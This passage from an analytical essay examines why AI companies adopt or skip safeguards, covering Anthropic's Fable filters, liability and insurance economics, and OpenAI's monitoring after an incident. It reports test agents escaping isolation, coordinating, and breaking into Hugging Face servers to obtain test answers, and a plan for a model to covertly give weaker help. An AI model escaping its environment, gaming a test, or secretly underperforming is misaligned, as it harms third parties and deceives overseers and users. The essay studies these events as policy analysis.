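The system card uses the third row as its comparison for biology. Anthropic judges that the new safeguards significantly reduce the risk of novel weapons compared with releasing Fable without them. It also concludes that the risk of catastrophe from such weapons is low but higher than for any earlier model. Both can be true because the safeguards reduce the danger of a model that is itself more dangerous than earlier ones.

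The company making this decision receives the income from a release but would bear only part of the harm, since most victims of a biological attack would be people who had never used its products. It may therefore accept a weaker filter than the public would want, even if it calculates the risk correctly.

### The filter on AI development

One of Fable's filters was meant to slow part of AI progress directly. It covers a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models, such as building systems for pretraining, running training across many computers and designing AI chips. Anthropic writes in the system card that it worries about accelerating other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. If the filter works as intended, it has a negative capabilities externality.

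Anthropic at first intended to hide the filter from users. According to the original text, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable would deliberately give less effective help without telling users, instead of switching to Opus. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The reaction was so hostile that Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and made the filter visible. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected the main objections. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, was appalled that a company could covertly take away tools he needed for his work, and called this "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate safety concerns to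 justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, objected that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's would lose help with the AI part of their research.

thezvi pointed out that hiding the filter made it harder to evade. People who see the switch to Opus know they have triggered the filter, so a visible filter has to block more requests to be equally effective. He still thought hiding it was a serious mistake, because many people whom the filter never affected would suspect sabotage whenever Fable gave a strange answer about machine learning. He argued that visibly switching ten times as many requests to Opus would do less damage.

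Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was still allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while denying that use to others, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Making the filter visible did not address this objection. thezvi thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help its competitors, but that these are probably commercial as well as safety-related. One of his readers suggested another commercial reason, that Fable might have learned trade secrets from Anthropic's internal documents and could reveal them.

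The filter's effect on other developers is probably small. A competitor that triggers it still gets help from Opus 4.8, which was available before Fable's release, so the competitor is no slower than before and loses only some of the extra speed that an unrestricted Fable would have provided. The competitor can also use Fable for ordinary programming, which makes up much of the work of developing AI and which the filter barely affects.

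Any effect on overall progress depends on what Anthropic does with its advantage. Amodei says a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices, but acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic uses a larger lead to wait for better safeguards, as it did in November, the filter may slow the most advanced AI. Otherwise, the filter may mainly help Anthropic keep its lead, while income from Fable pays for a stronger model.

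## Why safeguards without paying customers may go unadopted

Anthropic would not have sold Fable without its filters, so they were worth their cost to the company. Few safeguards are that valuable to the company that pays for them. Removing dangerous material from training data, or monitoring a research model that no customer will use, brings in no money and mostly protects people with no connection to the company. A company that cared only about profit would not adopt such a safeguard unless it protected the company itself.

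### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Such a company adopts a safeguard when

R + L > C

Here R is the revenue the safeguard adds, L is the reduction in the losses the company itself expects to bear, and C is the safety tax in money. For society, L also has to include the reduction in everyone else's losses, so a safeguard that isn't worthwhile for the company can still be worthwhile for society.

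Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has assets of $1 billion and one of its models has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage. A monitor would reduce this chance to 0.1% and cost $23 million a year, but customers would pay nothing extra for it.

| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses avoided each year | $9 million | $90 million |
| Cost of the monitor | $23 million | $23 million |
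| Net result | −$14 million | +$67 million |

The company can't lose more than the $1 billion it has, so the monitor is worth only 0.9% of that to the company, or $9 million. Society would avoid 0.9% of $10 billion in harm, or $90 million. The company therefore leaves out a monitor that would prevent nearly $4 of harm for every dollar it cost.

An extra $20 million a year from customers would change the company's decision, but customers usually pay for things that help them. They might pay for the monitor if it let agents work longer without interruption, as auto mode does, or if the company also used it to improve the model's answers. Either way, they would do more with AI, and their payments could fund a stronger model. So the revenue that gets a safeguard adopted often comes with a capabilities externality, and a safeguard without one may have no buyers. Hobbhahn argues for selling safety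 products and accepts this side effect for the sake of adoption. A company also has a good reason to adopt a filter it needs before it can release a model, but then the release itself is the side effect.

### Why companies bear so little of the harm

Without revenue, adoption depends on L. Markets punish some unsafe products because buyers avoid them and sellers lose their reputation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why this may work less well for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as they can't judge the safety of aviation software. Many of the people at risk are also not customers. The possible brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 cars in 2018 endangered pedestrians as well as buyers. Victims of a biological attack would be in the same position as those pedestrians, but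 they might never learn whether an AI model had helped the attacker.

Even a company that has to compensate its victims may not be able to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) observes that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

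In Shavell's model, a company takes care that costs it the equivalent of x. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does damage of l. Society does best when

x + p(x) × l

is as small as possible. A company that has assets y and is indifferent to risk minimises

x + p(x) × y

because y is the most it can lose. To see how much this matters, suppose that spending x million dollars a year on safety reduces the chance of an accident to 2% × e^(−x/10). If an accident would cost $10 billion, the best amount to spend is $30 million, which brings the chance down to 0.1%. A company with $1 billion stops at $6.9 million and leaves a chance of 1%. The monitor in the example is the $23 million of safety work that this company leaves undone. A company with $500 million or less would spend nothing.

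These results depend on the company's attitude to risk. Using the same framework, Friehe (2007) showed that a risk-averse company that can't pay in full may take more care than one that can. The leading AI companies are far richer than Shavell's utility, and could pay for an accident costing a few billion dollars. Limited ability to pay matters most for the catastrophes that make people want to slow AI down, because no company could pay for those.

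Competition increases C. Safety work takes time, and Askell and colleagues point out that delay is expensive if the first company to sell a new kind of system gains a lasting advantage. Suppose a safeguard would earn each of two companies $5 million a year, but a company that adopted it alone would also lose $30 million of sales to the other. The lone adopter would be $25 million worse off, and its rival $30 million better off. Each company does better by leaving the safeguard out, whatever the other does, so both leave it out and neither gets the $5 million.

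A rule that bound both companies would solve this problem, but they may also cooperate without one. Askell and colleagues think this is more likely when companies trust one another and would all gain a lot from cooperating or lose a lot from failing to. It also helps if a company risks little by cooperating first and gains little by not cooperating when others do. They acknowledge that being ahead may not be much of an advantage, since later companies can learn from the leader's mistakes. They also don't believe that companies care only about profit, but treat this as a worst case and warn that assuming it can help to make it true.

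### Rewards that do not come from customers

Fines and insurance can make the monitor in the example worthwhile without improving the product. The table shows how some possible changes would affect the company's decision.

| What changes | Company's yearly gain from adopting the monitor |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −$14 million |
| Customers pay $20 million more | +$6 million |
| A $50 million fine for having no monitor, with a 40% chance of being caught | +$6 million |
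| Full insurance, with a lower premium for companies that have the monitor | +$67 million |
| Full insurance, with the same premium either way | −$23 million |

Stricter liability would not help here, because the company already expects an accident to cost it everything it owns, but the form of liability can still matter. Under strict liability, a company pays for every accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care frees them from liability. If courts expected $30 million of safety spending in the example, a company with about $3.7 billion would spend the full $30 million. Under strict liability, only a company that could pay the whole $10 billion would spend that much. The company with $1 billion would spend less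 than $30 million under either rule.

Insurance can make up for the company's lack of assets. In the example, full insurance at a fair price would cost $100 million a year without the monitor and $10 million with it, so the company would save far more than it spent on the monitor. But few companies would buy such insurance voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses they could never have paid. If the government made insurance compulsory and insurers couldn't tell who had a monitor, companies would have even less reason to adopt one. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) finds that it may then be better to require companies to own a minimum amount of assets, although this can exclude some whose work is worthwhile.

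Insurers can usually confirm that a factory has installed a safety device, but they find it much harder to know how well the factory trains its staff. They would have the same difficulty with AI companies. An insurer could check whether a monitor covered every research project, but it could hardly predict whether employees would stop a valuable experiment when the monitor raised an alarm.

A regulator could require the monitor. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's call for regulation that would make companies invest in safeguards against the misuse of facial recognition. But a regulator has to know which safeguards to require. Shavell adds that a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it may do too much of a risky activity. A rule requiring misuse classifiers would therefore get them adopted but would not limit the permission effect. A company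 could follow the rule, release its models much more widely, and leave the remaining risk to the public. Accurately priced insurance would discourage this, because every release that added to the risk would raise the premium.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a partly speculative essay, suggests that a company may keep its best safety methods to itself because it wants to be known, especially by business customers, as "the only safe lab". The essay cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, in which people from the self-driving car industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. A safeguard may also do little for a company's reputation if it prevents an accident that outsiders didn't know was likely.

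### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI had never intended to release. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

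The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up on an impossible task, and used riskier methods the longer they worked. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour.

OpenAI had safeguards that could have helped, but it used them mainly on its products. Customers' agents ran with misuse classifiers, Auto-review and instructions to stay within bounds, while the agents in the test had none of these. OpenAI later ran Auto-review on records of the incident and found in preliminary experiments that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not connected them to this test.

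This seems consistent with the adoption rule, but there are other explanations. OpenAI ran the test to measure what the models could do, and a filter against hacking would have hidden that. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm. However, OpenAI was already monitoring many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, though no customer was paying for this. It had considered those its riskiest uses of AI, and it underestimated the danger of the tests.

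OpenAI also failed to act on several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in May an internal team noticed agents communicating and getting onto the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. More research into detection would not have changed that decision.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

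OpenAI then extended its monitoring to much of its research. The new requirement, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company estimated that monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computation as running the monitored models. If those models used 30% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use another 6%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers.

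The monitoring therefore costs a lot and earns little or nothing, so by the adoption rule OpenAI must now expect to lose more from accidents than it did before. It has good reason to, since after the incident it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, and other states told it to preserve documents. But the incident may not account for the whole change, because OpenAI had a second reason to spend more: in August it concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical cybersecurity abilities.

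In October OpenAI described a larger system. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes that use little compute first check the model's activations for most work. An AI reviewer then reads anything they flag, along with a random 5% of what they clear, to help the company find what the probes miss. Another agent investigates anything the reviewer marks as suspicious. Internal coding and the most advanced training skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

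The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI tested its monitoring system on a simulation of the July incident. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI built the system after studying the incident, so this result probably overstates how well the system works. A real escape in September is stronger evidence. A model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days.

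### Whether outside researchers only replace what companies would do

If companies buy as much safety as suits them, outsiders who fund or do safety research may achieve less than they hope. Suppose outsiders do $5 million of safety work for a company that would otherwise have spent $6.9 million. The company can cut its own spending to $1.9 million, leaving the chance of an accident unchanged at 1%, and can spend the savings on making its models more capable.

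This argument is strong when outsiders do work that the company was about to do, but weaker when they find a better method. If researchers make every dollar of safety work twice as effective, the chance of an accident in the example becomes 2% × e^(−x/5). The company still does best by spending $6.9 million, but the chance of an accident falls to 0.5%. Outsiders can also do work that companies have little reason to do. This may include data filtering for open-weight models, since a developer gains little from protecting people against copies it no longer controls.

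The Hugging Face incident supports part of the sceptical argument. OpenAI already had monitors that could have caught the agents, so another research project on monitoring might not have helped. An outside auditor might have helped a lot by asking which tests had no monitor.

### Whether preventing small accidents removes useful warnings

Safety work might do harm by preventing accidents that would have alarmed people. Companies and governments respond to dangers they can see, and a minor accident that a safeguard prevents can't lead to more spending on safety or stricter laws. On this view, limited accidents are useful while AI is too weak to cause irreversible harm. Once AI is strong enough to take control from people, strong safeguards would be essential because the first visible failure could be catastrophic.

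OpenAI's response gives this argument some support, because a public break-in led to changes that weeks of internal warnings had not. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) discussed the break-in at the time as a possible reason for regulation. *On closed-door AI safety research* similarly suggests that MechaHitler, an embarrassing public failure of a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, may have been good for safety in the short term. It also suggests that xAI might have avoided the failure if other companies had shared their research.

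However, monitoring also reveals warning signs that people would otherwise miss. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had not caught, so it paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. The escape in September also led to a pause, without another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. In both cases, the company got its warning with much less harm to other people than that break-in caused.

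The public doesn't benefit from such warnings if the company keeps them secret. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the US government plans to have AI companies notify it of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A duty to report would preserve much of what people learn from accidents while allowing companies to prevent the damage. Leaving out a safeguard in the hope of a useful accident is a worse plan, because nobody can choose how serious the accident will be. Warnings also don't reliably lead to laws. Three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, President Trump was still rejecting calls for more regulation.

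### Whether careful companies fall behind

Optional safeguards may also change which company leads. Careful companies adopt them and lose some speed, while reckless companies don't. A more capable model attracts more investment and helps to build the next one, so a small gap can grow. Without regulation, safety research could leave a more reckless company in the lead than if nobody had done the research.

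How serious this is depends on the safety tax. If progress were proportional to the computation available for research, a company that gave up 1% of it would be less than four days behind after a year, and one that gave up 10% would be about five weeks behind. If leading companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei thinks, five weeks could matter, but four days probably would not. Reducing the computation a safeguard needs therefore also makes a careful company less likely to be overtaken.

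A company that leaves out safeguards may not stay ahead, because an accident could lead it to pause its research. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted almost four weeks in total, and other research stopped for longer. But OpenAI chose to pause, and a more reckless company might carry on after an accident and stay ahead.

This is a better reason to regulate than to avoid safety research. OpenAI, which now pays for extensive monitoring, says every developer should monitor its most capable models. In *Pacing our model development*, it reports asking California to amend SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, to require monitoring during training and testing. The amendment would impose a similar cost on OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that, but it would also reduce the advantage a company gets from being careless.

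### What companies study and what they use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for effects of commercial incentives on published research. Of 9,439 generative AI papers published by five large AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, they classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' safety papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when people use AI, such as misinformation, persuasion, and medical or financial advice. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to investigate or publicise harm from their own products.

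But the universities did hardly better, at 6%, and they don't sell AI models, so commercial incentives can't be the only reason for the neglect. As Strauss and colleagues note, researchers outside the companies can rarely get data on how people use the products. Published papers are also an imperfect guide to what companies do. Calvin French-Owen, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished.

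Evidence about the safeguards companies use is thinner, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Independent researchers have compared several developers on only two safeguards. METR's assessment covers monitoring, and the study by O'Brien and colleagues covers data filtering less thoroughly.

| Safeguard | Known use | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use them in products | It can release stronger models and avoid blame for misuse |
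| Internal monitoring | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use it, with gaps | It avoids accidents and finds faults in its training |
| Data filtering | Moonshot AI has published a comparison; several other companies mention it with few details | Little, apart from a better reputation |
| Unlearning | Most published results are experiments on open models | Little, except where privacy or copyright law requires deletion |

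Classifiers became more attractive as they became cheaper to run. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use a cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier. Monitoring spread after accidents, and both Anthropic and OpenAI extended theirs in August 2026, soon after their models had broken into real systems.

Companies therefore adopt safeguards most when these protect their own sales and systems, which fits the adoption rule. But unlearning is often reversible and data filtering is hard to correct after training, so even a company that cared a great deal about safety might choose classifiers and monitoring first. Open-weight models are a better test of the rule, because data filtering is often the most durable safeguard available for them, yet few of their developers seem to use it.

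The next evidence may come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce how it will check that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

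An auditor who can see all of a company's research could find the kind of gap that OpenAI missed and tell an insurer whether the company's monitors were running. But a company that ignores the accord faces mainly damage to its reputation, since Trump opposes further regulation, arguing that it would hinder the United States in competing with China. The deadlines cover monitoring and oversight, but not the removal of dangerous knowledge from models. Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, have not signed the accord.
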